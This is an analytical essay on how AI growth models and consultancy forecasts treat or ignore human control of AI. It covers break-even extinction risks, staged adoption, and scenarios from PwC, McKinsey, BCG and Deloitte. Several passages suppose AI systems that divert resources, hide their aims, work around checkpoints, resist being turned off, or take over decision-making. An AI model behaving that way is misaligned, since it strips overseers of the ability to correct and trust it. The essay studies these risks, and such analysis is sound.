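In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The figure comes from a short formula:

growth = (return on capital − wear and tear − impatience) ÷ 2.

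Korinek and Suh assume that capital returns 50% of its value each year, that 10% wears out, and that households discount future well-being by 4% a year. Growth is then (50 − 10 − 4) ÷ 2, or 18% a year, where the 2 measures how much households dislike uneven consumption. The return on capital is so high because machines in the model can do all the work. The entire return goes to a household that owns both the capital and the labor. Korinek and Suh cite a paper on existential risk in their review of earlier research, but nothing in their equations represents alignment or control.

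*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is a model of AI development and the wider economy that anyone can run online. In the model, investment buys chips and research, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change how much computing power full automation needs, how quickly chip production can expand, and whether displaced workers find other jobs.

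In *GATE*, a benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize a typical household's consumption over time. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much work AI will be able to do, but not about whether AI will do it as people wish. They can also assume that investors ignore some benefits of research and so invest too little in AI, but there is no matching option for harms.

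Users of Epoch AI's model can cap the size of the largest AI training runs, as a regulator might. No AI system in the model does any harm, so in the results the cap slows automation without preventing any harm. Epoch AI's discussion of the model's limitations covers data shortages, labor markets and competition between AI companies. It doesn't cover alignment, so control is "absent" here too.

### Where the equations assume control

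None of these models contains an equation that says "people control AI". The control assumption is spread across four parts of the models:

| Assumption | Where it enters | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no aims or consumption of its own | Korinek and Suh divide output between household consumption and investment | Some output would go to whatever the AI systems wanted |
| Owners can always redirect AI | In Restrepo's model, computing power moves to the work that adds most to output | Computing power could stay on work that nobody asked for |
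| Property rights hold | Computing power earns its market value, and the owner collects the money | AI systems, or people who had seized them, could keep the income |
| All output reaches human households | The planner in *GATE* maximizes the consumption of a household that represents everyone | Output could rise while people had less |

The assumptions can fail separately. For example, a company might be unable to redirect a system that still earns it money, or a stolen system might follow the thief's instructions perfectly.

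### Objections to treating AI as capital

Critics of these models, including some economists, think the main problem is the concepts and not the algebra. They have at least five objections.

Capital and labor may be the wrong categories for advanced AI. A forklift is capital because it can't choose where to work, learn another trade or start a business. Advanced AI might do all of these, like a worker, and companies might also copy it by the million, like a machine. Anyone who classifies it as capital may assume, without noticing, that it has no aims, just as other machines have none.

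AI systems could also become consumers. If they controlled money and had goals of their own, they might spend it on things that served no human purpose. An economist would have to decide whether to count this spending as consumption, and whose welfare it improved.

Another objection is that AI might change what people want. Economists usually take people's wants as given and judge an economy by how well it satisfies them. If an AI system understood people much better than they understood themselves, it might persuade them to want a product, and their higher spending on it would be poor evidence that they were better off.

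Property rights are worth something only while courts, police and record keepers enforce them. If AI does that work, as it could in Restrepo's economy, ownership depends on AI being controllable. Secure ownership therefore can't justify a model's assumption that AI stays controllable.

In these models, AI and people can also trade, but neither can take things by force. Restrepo borrows the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" that works for people in exchange for computing power. Real countries sometimes invade their trading partners, and a much stronger country may gain more from conquest than from trade.

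The dispute over ownership came up in a debate about inequality. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital lost value if there weren't enough workers to use it. He thinks Piketty is probably right about the future, when wealth may keep concentrating without strong redistribution. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that the distribution of wealth among humans may be the wrong question if AI and robots can replace all human labor. He asks why people would keep their capital, or even survive, and objects to the assumption that AIs won't own much property.

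In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that human property could survive without human control if AIs were given property rights and came to rely on the same system as people. They would then avoid stealing from humans or killing them, because doing so would undermine a system they valued. This might work if AIs couldn't easily keep a property system for themselves while excluding people. Even then, some of the income that growth models assign to human owners would belong to AIs.

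"Control" can also mean how much say citizens would have over companies and their assets, as it does in Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI*. On this measure, a public investment fund or a universal grant of capital gives people more control than a basic income does. But a shareholder vote has little effect if the company's managers can't make its AI systems carry out the result.

### Why output might grow anyway

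Some economists accept that AI could be dangerous but disagree that their profession is confused. One reply is that economists often expect weaker AI, and anyone who thinks AI will remain a tool for decades has little reason to model its aims. This is a disagreement about technology. The reply applies to Acemoglu's estimate but not to the models of full automation, which assume AI that can do everything people can.

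Some of the growth models' main results may hold even if AI is misaligned. AI systems with their own aims would probably still need chips, electricity and factories, so output could grow quickly. The labor share could also fall toward zero, since it measures only what people earn from work.

If AI systems diverted a tenth of the household's capital (an invented figure) to their own projects each year after full automation, the effect on the household would be the same as another 10% of its machines wearing out. Under Korinek and Suh's formula, its part of the economy would grow by (50 − 20 − 4) ÷ 2, or 13% a year, instead of 18%.

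If the AI systems consumed nothing and put all their output into building more machines, their capital would grow by 40% a year (50% minus the 10% that wears out), even without further diversions. They would soon own most of the economy. Total growth would approach 40%, more than double the rate in the original scenario, although people would be worse off than if they had kept control.

A forecast of rapid growth isn't necessarily wrong because it ignores alignment, but problems with controlling AI could make it wrong. A war between people and AI systems could destroy factories, and owners who feared losing control might shut their systems down. Official figures could also miss production outside the markets that statisticians measure. A few growth models, including one from RAND, do account for the possibility that people lose control of AI.

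### Output and human welfare

Output and human welfare can also diverge while people keep control. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers have no wages to spend. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 items in total. The machines could produce 10,000, but nobody would buy the rest.

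In a simple model of the same problem,

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend).

Imas starts with basic spending of 38 and assumes that people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, which gives an output of 100. AI then cuts labor's share of income from 60% to 5%. Most income goes to owners, who spend much less of it, so average spending per extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, and output falls to about 52. Imas considers such a fall unlikely in practice, partly because owners would find new things to buy and governments would probably redistribute some of the income.

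The model has no AI consumers, but they are easy to add. Suppose AI systems took half of the owners' income and spent all of it on their own projects. People and AI systems together would then spend 61.5 cents of each extra dollar, and output would double to about 104. Human consumption would rise only from about 52 to 55, and the AI systems would use the other 49. An official who looked only at output would think the economy had recovered.

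Imas points out that people's welfare could fall a lot even as the economy grows. If people also lose control of AI, growth may be a very poor measure of their welfare. Claims about welfare therefore depend much more than claims about output on the assumption that AI stays controllable.

This includes one of Restrepo's more reassuring results, that total wages won't fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so competition has to leave workers as a whole at least as well off outside the zone as in it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument has a problem if the zone has to compete for scarce resources such as land, but adds that people own those resources too. The argument also requires AI systems to leave the zone alone and respect people's claim to the land.

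The policy advice also depends on AI staying under control. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation from about year 14 of their baseline AGI scenario, although society would eventually give up nearly all of the output that full automation could provide. This assumes the government can stop AI from taking over more tasks. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns. Either policy could prevent extreme inequality if the owners of computing power kept control of it. Otherwise, the government might have no way to collect the money, even if the law gave every citizen an equal share.

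## What happens when economic models let control fail

A growth model that assumes AI always obeys its owners can estimate what people would gain from AI, but not how much risk that gain would justify. A few economists have tried to estimate the largest risk worth taking. For AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, their answers range from about a 35% chance of human extinction to about 1 in 100,000. They disagree mostly about the value of life and of extra wealth rather than about AI.

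### RAND's tools and agents

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job a person can, and firms can make more of them. Sytsma writes in the summary that Agent World assumes safe and aligned AI, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. The report therefore belongs in the category "stated and held fixed".

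Both worlds use the same production function:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labor)^0.65.

Labor means human workers in Tool World, but it also includes AI agents in Agent World. The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy has. Technology improves through research, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive in Tool World, whereas in Agent World AI can do the research itself.

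Nobody knows the right values for many of these inputs, so Sytsma picked ranges, drew values from them at random and ran the model 1,000 times. For example, an agent could be worth 1 to 10 human workers, or 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can support had the most influence on the results, and Sytsma calls its range, 0.00001 to 0.01, "extremely speculative". The runs therefore show what follows from the chosen ranges but don't measure how likely each outcome is.

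| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, with Tool World as 1 | 1 | 3.55 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, but the median difference is 2.6 points. Over 20 years, 2.6 points would make an economy about 65% larger, so the figure of 3.55 is due in large part to a minority of runs with explosive growth. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows more slowly because its agents are inefficient and lack computing power.

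### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma then asks how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for its lower output. The answer depends on risk aversion, which measures how strongly someone prefers a guaranteed result to a gamble with the same average. At a risk aversion of 1, a rise in income from $50,000 to $100,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000. At 2, the second rise is worth half as much as the first.

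The test has three steps:

1. Add up each run's output through 2045, counting each year's output 8% less than the previous year's.
2. Find the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as the gamble over all 1,000 runs.
3. Calculate how much Tool World's amount would have to rise to match Agent World's.

With a risk aversion of 0.5, Tool World needs a 23% boost, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. With a risk aversion of 10, it needs a 10% boost, worth 1.2 times GDP. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion.

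These boosts are surprisingly small for an economy that ends up 3.55 times as large. Most of the extra output comes late, when discounting has reduced its value, and a cautious planner gives little weight to the most favorable runs. Sytsma considers the threshold "relatively modest" if the alternative could be extinction. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

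Sytsma also estimates that letting agents start to multiply a year earlier would be worth about 60% of GDP, or 5% a month. A 24-month delay would therefore cost 1.2 times GDP, as much as the most cautious planner would lose by giving up agents altogether. Sytsma concludes that safety measures causing a longer delay would cost too much. The paper also warns that rushing might compromise safety, but AI is safe in every run of its model, so delay in the model has a cost and no benefit. Two years of testing could easily be worth that cost if it prevented a disaster.

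### A break-even probability

The RAND test shows how valuable safety would need to be, but not the chance of disaster that would make it that valuable. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, derives that chance from Sytsma's results.

Suppose Agent World has a probability *q* of losing all its output for the whole period. A planner with a risk aversion of 0.5 values output by its square root. The risk multiplies the expected square root by (1 − *q*), so it multiplies the equivalent guaranteed amount by (1 − *q*)². Without the risk, Agent World was worth 1.23 times as much as Tool World. The advantage disappears when

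(1 − *q*)² = 1/1.23 ≈ 0.81,

which makes *q* about 10%.

With a risk aversion of 1 or more, the standard formula gives zero output a value of minus infinity, so any chance of zero output, even one in a trillion, cancels the whole gain. This absurd result follows from the formula and is not evidence about AI.

The formula works better for disasters that people survive, such as what Apollo Research calls a bounded loss of control. The table shows the probability that would cancel Agent World's advantage if the danger were the same in every run:

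| Risk aversion | Boost Tool World needs | Losing half of output | Losing 90% | Losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 28% | 8% | Any chance |
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 2% | Any chance |

For a planner with a risk aversion of 2, a 1 in 50 chance of losing 90% of output would be enough to make Tool World the better choice. Sytsma's model can't show whether the real chance is above or below 1 in 50, because it assumes the chance is zero.

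### Jones's AI dilemma

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids the infinities by giving death a value of zero and adding a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this formula for a person's well-being in a year:

well-being = constant + consumption^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is risk aversion. When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of consumption.

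To set the constant, Jones uses estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If today's consumption counts as 1 and risk aversion is 2, the constant is 7. Well-being is 7 − 1/1, or 6, today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it can't justify a large chance of losing one's life.

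In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some risk of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate,

where the value of life is in years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side starts at 6%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

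If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side starts at 12% and people should never use the AI. The decision depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%, and Jones says both numbers are "completely made up".

Jones's second model doesn't need them. It asks for the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10%. People in this model discount the future by 2% a year, half of it from impatience and half from ordinary mortality. With a risk aversion of 2, their total well-being is

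7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate).

This gives a total of 325 at 2% growth and about 341.7 at 10%. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 325/341.7, or a 4.9% risk of extinction. Infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk only to 7.1%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
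| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also finds cures that double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People are then risking death in exchange for longer lives, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. The column for 10% growth alone suits a reader who doubts that AI would double life expectancy.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse because there would be no future generations. They would accept less risk than the maximum levels in the table.

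How much risk is acceptable also depends on income. Someone in a very poor country gains more from growth and might reasonably accept a gamble that a rich American would refuse. A single risk threshold for all of humanity doesn't account for that conflict.

None of this shows what the actual risk is. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of slides for a February 2026 seminar, lists experts' personal guesses at the chance of doom, from about 0% (Yann LeCun) to about 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Yoshua Bengio at about 20%. A one-time risk of 20% in exchange for 10% growth would be acceptable at a risk aversion of 1, but at 2 it would be about four times the highest acceptable risk.

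### Adopting slowly and learning about the danger

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time and learn about its dangers along the way.

In their main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one improves faster. At the start, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back to the old one, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

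By Bayes' rule, the 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower for a better technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits are far in the future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate of 4%, so it doesn't cover explosive growth.

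In this model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The disasters Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind are mostly harmful uses, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, although they also mention existential risk. They chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less extreme harms. Their model comes closest to loss of control in the sectors that can't switch back. One of their examples is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm students, even though the chatbots have no aims of their own.

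The model is less convincing for AI that hides its aims, like the leading system in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario. Years without a disaster would then be poor evidence of safety, but society would still grow more confident. It would adopt AI in the most dangerous sectors last, when a failure would do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology. They acknowledge that if it does, early experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

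### Growth after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that slow human decisions would hold the economy back, so explosive growth of 20% to 30% a year would require AI to take over management, politics and other high-level decisions. If they are right, people lose control even in the best outcome, which they call "cornucopia". In that outcome, AI rules and nobody can overrule it, but people flourish because it is aligned.

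This claim is probably too strong. A company's board can keep the power to dismiss its managers without approving every purchase, and people might keep a similar veto over AI. Growiec and Prettner expect powerful AI to raise growth somewhat without a takeover, but their calculations leave out this possibility and compare a takeover with growth of only 1.75% a year.

They divide the path to disaster into four steps, each with its own probability: very powerful AI arrives (*p*₁), it takes over (*p*₂), it is misaligned from the start (*p*₃), or it starts out aligned but isn't corrigible (*p*₄). A corrigible system is one whose goals can adapt when they turn out to be wrong. The chance of doom is

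*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄].

With invented values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 25%, this comes to 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 16%. Half of the danger in this example comes from AI that was aligned when it took over.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which a takeover could go wrong:

- The AI doesn't care about people and uses the resources they need.
- Its goals leave out something essential, such as fresh water.
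- Its goals include something deadly, such as a new and extremely addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects that build up, and the AI doesn't correct them.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

The last one needs no conflict between people and machines. A forecaster who finds the idea of hostile AI far-fetched could still include it.

### Why the acceptable risk varies so much

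Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept for growth of 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The planner should accept a 45% risk if risk aversion is 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 if it is 2, which is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

The main reason is the starting level of consumption, which Growiec and Prettner measure in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people start with about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is nearly $2 billion per year of life. Using Jones's value and leaving the rest of their calculation unchanged raises the acceptable risk to about 8%.

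So the figure of 1 in 100,000 isn't a good reason to reject AI. An 8% limit would still rule out many of the risks that experts mention.

A risk aversion of 1 also leads to strange results. At the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after the takeover, because consumption grows so fast in the meantime and later generations count for so little. At a risk aversion of 2, extinction would have to be at least 379 years away. Anyone who finds it appalling to accept extinction after 42 years has a reason to distrust the high thresholds that a risk aversion of 1 produces, including Jones's 35%.

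Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much people should pay for safety. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in that future grows by 30% a year, so it would make up the difference in about seven years. The calculation assumes, without showing, that money can remove the risk entirely. Still, the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, according to an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. Their conclusion that this was far too little would hold even if their numbers changed greatly, as long as spending more reduces the risk at least slightly.

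### Which conclusions change

Some common advice changes as soon as a model includes a serious failure, although the size of the change depends on further assumptions:

| If AI always stays under control | If control can fail | What the new conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More growth is always worth having | Even infinite consumption may not justify a risk of a few percent | Risk aversion well above 1, and no large gain in life expectancy |
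| Delay only costs money | Delay can pay for itself | People using the time to learn about the danger or reduce it |
| A faster-improving technology deserves faster adoption | It may deserve slower adoption | Damage that is large, hard to reverse and greater for more capable AI |
| Firms that bear the cost of AI can choose when to adopt it | Firms adopt it too early | Other people bearing part of the damage |

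The argument in the last row is the most secure because it doesn't require estimating the probability of extinction or putting a price on it. Economists have made the same argument about pollution for decades.

A precise limit on acceptable risk is much less reliable, because it depends on a guess about AI and a judgment about how bad extinction would be. Policymakers who quote the limit should state both.

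### The Dallas Fed's extinction path

At least one central bank has published a chart that includes human extinction as a possible outcome of AI. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025), Wynne and Derr plot US GDP per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. On one path, AI ends scarcity and incomes soar. On another, machines overtake human intelligence, become malevolent and eventually cause human extinction. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the extinction line as collapsing to zero, although GDP per person is undefined when there are no people.

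Wynne and Derr present both extreme paths as hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight. They prefer a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs. Their preferred forecast doesn't consider different outcomes for control, although the chart does, and they give no probability for any path. They also make the danger look narrower than it is by requiring malevolent machines. For Growiec and Prettner, a conflict between what an AI pursues and what people need is enough. A disaster could also leave survivors with much lower incomes, which would be a different line on the chart.

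"Little weight" could mean 1% or one in a million, and the difference matters. An extra 0.3 points of growth a year for ten years would raise incomes by about 3%. Under Jones's assumptions, with a risk aversion of 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, an extinction risk of about 0.2% would cancel a permanent gain of that size. AI that adds so little to growth is probably less dangerous than AI that could end scarcity, so Wynne and Derr would need a separate risk estimate for each path.

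## Why consultancies present AI as a manageable tool

PwC, one of the world's largest consulting and accounting firms, presents three scenarios, and AI makes the world richer in all of them. Its *Value in motion* (2025) estimates that AI could add about 15 percentage points to global growth by 2035 if companies use it responsibly, 8 if trust and cooperation are weaker, and 1 in the pessimistic case, where most companies use it recklessly.

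Consultancy reports reach many executives who will never read a paper on growth models. The firms that write them also sell AI projects, and there is some evidence, though weaker than it looks, that they leave out loss of control because mentioning it would be bad for business.

### What the headline figures measure

In 2023, McKinsey announced that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy and give workers "superpowers". *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of automation from McKinsey's research institute, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, 44% with software agents and 13% with robots. It puts the value at about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, under a middle scenario for adoption.

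Yee and colleagues got the 57% by splitting about 800 occupations into 2,000 activities and comparing what machines can do with the human skill each activity requires. This comparison tests whether a machine can do a task, but not whether it will do it the way an employer wants.

The $2.9 trillion is the total wages now paid for the hours of work that machines would take over. Suppose a company pays 100 clerks $50,000 each, and agents take over 40% of their hours. The estimate would include $2 million, whether the clerks spend the freed time on new products or on correcting the agents. Yee and colleagues explain in an endnote that the figure represents resources that could move to other uses, and that they did not analyze the effect on GDP. An executive who reads only the summary will see the figure described as "economic value" that the United States could unlock.

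Boston Consulting Group (BCG) looks much further ahead. *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026) describes four worlds in 2050, based on 100 long-term trends, a century of historical data and dozens of interviews. Economic growth ranges from 1.8% to 5.0% a year across the four scenarios. They differ in many ways besides AI, including trade, climate policy and the power of governments, so this range doesn't measure the effect of AI.

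### When recklessness only costs a missed gain

PwC's figures are the most useful for studying control because its scenarios explicitly vary how carefully companies use AI. About two-thirds of companies have fully responsible practices in the best scenario, while about two-thirds do no more than the law requires in the worst.

The methodology for PwC's *Value in motion* describes a simulation of how individual companies adopt AI. Its inputs include the number and severity of AI incidents, the public's trust in a company's AI, and the company's budget for "Responsible AI". The simulation passes only two results to the economic model: how much AI companies adopt, and how many tasks move from people to machines. In the model, a serious incident can reduce adoption, but it can't destroy a factory or shut down a bank.

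PwC also chose how much adopting AI would raise productivity in each scenario:

| Scenario | Productivity gain from adopting AI (assumed) | New human tasks for every ten automated (assumed) | AI's contribution to growth, 2023–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Based Transformation | 33% | 12 | 14.7 points |
| Tense Transition | 17% | 10 | 7.7 points |
| Turbulent Times | 1% | 8 | 0.8 points |

The contributions in the last column are roughly proportional to the assumed productivity gains. PwC said its analysis "reveals" that the gains depend on responsible deployment, but the model mostly returns PwC's own assumptions. BCG made a different assumption. In its Digital Darwinism scenario, corporations dominate a lightly regulated world, and the economy still grows 4% a year, faster than the 3.4% of the past 25 years.

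PwC deducts losses from climate change in its growth forecasts but makes no similar deduction for damage by AI. In every scenario, it subtracts 6.8 percentage points from growth for physical damage such as extreme weather, and a further 1.7 to 3.3 points for power plants and other assets that companies abandon as they cut emissions. If AI incidents reduced growth by a quarter as much as this physical damage, AI's contribution in the Turbulent Times scenario would fall from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 0.9.

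Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the difference. PwC took its climate figure from a study whose 90% confidence interval ran from 3.6% to 15.5% of income per person, and *Nature* has since retracted the paper. PwC is keeping the deduction while it waits for a revision. It did have a published estimate to start from, whereas nobody has supplied one for AI incidents in a form that central banks use. PwC also warns that its kind of economic model is poorly suited to sudden breaks such as financial crises, geopolitical shocks and climate tipping points. A serious loss of control over AI would also be a break of this kind.

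### Harm that the world recovers from

The other firms do describe AI causing harm. In BCG's AI Abundance scenario, AI-enhanced cyberattacks disable hospitals, power grids and transport in the 2030s and affect more than a billion people. Most observers in the scenario blame governments trying to slow their rivals. In 2035, countries sign a treaty that opens the largest AI models to inspection. By 2050, the world economy has more than tripled.

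These attacks are a disaster, but the AI does what the attackers want. The recovery also depends on AI remaining controllable, since an inspection regime is much less useful if the systems can hide what they are doing. In the same scenario, some companies consist entirely of AI agents, so they would have no employees to notice if the agents stopped serving the owners. Lang and colleagues present these companies mainly as formidable competitors.

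One of Deloitte's two scenario sets on AI in business, *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise*, looks ahead to the end of 2027. Its scenarios differ in whether the gains from AI are widely shared and whether AI meets companies' performance goals. In one, The Bubble Bursts, AI keeps producing polished work with subtle errors. Companies that cut staff too early end up short of people, and the technology industry goes into a downturn. This serious reliability problem leads to job losses and lower profits than expected.

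In its 2026 set of four scenarios, Deloitte asks whether companies will treat AI agents as workers or as infrastructure, and again who will gain. The Hollowed Middle comes close to describing a loss of control. In it, companies let agents handle chains of tasks and pass only the messiest problems to people. With fewer people watching, mistakes can spread quickly and in unexpected ways. In The Output Engine, staff have so much AI work to approve that they may approve it without really checking it.

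Deloitte gives good advice for these situations. It recommends checkpoints that are hard to bypass and tells managers to worry if approval speed becomes their main measure of success. But the mistakes in its scenarios are accidents. None of its agents conceals an error or works around a checkpoint, so a company that prepared only for Deloitte's four futures might not test for either behavior.

### Why trust is a poor substitute for control

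PwC's *The leader's guide to value in motion* mentions loss of control when it says that for AI to disappoint, "it doesn't need to run amok or take control of humanity". The guide presents the outcome as depending on whether business leaders trust AI enough to rebuild their companies around it. That is a reasonable claim about disappointment, but the guide has no scenario in which AI does run amok.

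A company's trust in an AI system may not match its actual control over it. It may distrust a system that it could easily correct and adopt it too slowly, or trust a system that hides its mistakes and adopt it too fast. PwC recognizes that trust should rest on how well the AI works, but its scenarios include only the error of trusting too little. If many companies trusted AI systems that they shouldn't, the result would look like PwC's Trust-Based Transformation scenario for several years, with rapid adoption and high reported productivity.

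The term "responsible AI" raises a similar problem because it describes what companies do, not how their systems respond. PwC assumes that responsible practices work, but a company could follow every recommended practice and still buy a model with aims that its developer failed to detect.

McKinsey treats control of AI as a management question. Yee and colleagues ask leaders whether they are "building trust and ensuring safety", and advise enough oversight to manage risk "without limiting efficiency and innovation". They also warn that managers may find it harder to stay accountable as automation reduces their direct control. McKinsey does not adjust its $2.9 trillion figure for any of these concerns. The four detailed case studies are all successes, including a utility whose agents resolve more than two million customer calls a year with no person involved.

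BCG discusses loss of control most explicitly, but outside its four scenarios. In a separate chapter on shocks, Lang and colleagues imagine AI that improves itself and reshapes the world without human input. They write that even if this AI didn't go rogue, it could be "very difficult to turn off". They list it alongside nuclear fusion and a cure for aging, and don't suggest that leaders plan for any of them.

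| Report | Headline or axes | What failure mostly means | Treatment of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues (McKinsey) | $2.9 trillion a year in the US by 2030 | Companies capture less of the value | Mentioned without changing the estimate |
| PwC | AI adds 0.8 to 14.7 points to growth by 2035 | A smaller gain | Mentioned without changing any outcome |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Agents as labor or infrastructure; gains shared or concentrated | Spreading mistakes, exhausted staff and lost trust | Borderline: weaker oversight leads to more mistakes, but no agent resists correction |
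| Lang and colleagues (BCG) | Growth of 1.8% to 5.0% a year to 2050 | Cyberattacks, inequality and climate damage | Mentioned as a shock, outside the four scenarios |

### How a report can lead to a sale

A commercial explanation for this pattern would have four steps:

1. A firm publishes a large number that gets executives' attention.
2. The authors explain that the gain depends on changes inside the reader's own company, such as new workflows, training or AI governance.
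3. The firm offers to help make those changes.
4. Risks that a client can reduce, such as bias or weak security, become further services. A risk that no client can reduce has no service attached, and dwelling on it might persuade the client to wait.

The first three steps are easy to document for PwC. In the press release that announced its growth estimates, PwC also introduced agent OS, a product for connecting AI agents, and listed alliances with Microsoft, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. PwC says agent OS can build workflows up to ten times faster than traditional methods. It also wrote that the research had been "translated into reality" by one of its service portfolios.

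Other firms also connect research and marketing. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* cites the firm's own research while discussing Google's platform for AI agents. It predicts that "fluency and guardrails" will become the main constraint on adoption, so it treats safety measures as a way to use more AI. The technology news site The Information labels its article *Four AI Futures for Enterprise Tech* as partner content. The accounting firm EY supplied the four scenarios for the article's reader survey.

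The fourth step is an inference. These documents show that the firms use research to promote their services, but not how much of their income depends on AI, or that anyone softened a forecast to protect that income. Nobody would need to soften a forecast if a firm chooses its research topics by what clients ask about, because a subject that leads to no projects may never come up.

McKinsey says that its partners pay for all of its institute's work and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. This rules out a sponsor who pays for a particular answer, but the work could still have a more general bias because the partners earn their money by advising companies, including on the workflow redesign that Yee and colleagues recommend.

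### Whether the sales motive explains the omission

Consultancies sometimes alarm their clients. In its pessimistic scenario, PwC warns companies that careless use of AI could cost the world nearly 14 points of growth. PwC also sells audits and other assurance services, and its specialists in Responsible AI helped set the scenario's assumptions about how companies would behave. More alarm about AI could be good for that part of the business. Any commercial bias is therefore probably toward problems that the firm can offer to fix, rather than toward good news.

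Consultancies could sell services that reduce the risk of some forms of loss of control. They could help a client limit what its AI agents have permission to do, record the agents' actions, rehearse switching them off and keep enough trained staff to take over. Only a permanent, worldwide loss of control would leave consultancies with nothing to sell. The desire to sell services might therefore explain why BCG doesn't want leaders to plan for runaway AI, but it doesn't explain why PwC and McKinsey have so little on milder failures that would create work for them.

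If this version of the explanation is right, and incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face lead companies to buy more protection against their own agents, loss of control should soon become a regular topic in consultancy reports. Deloitte's advice about checkpoints may be an early sign.

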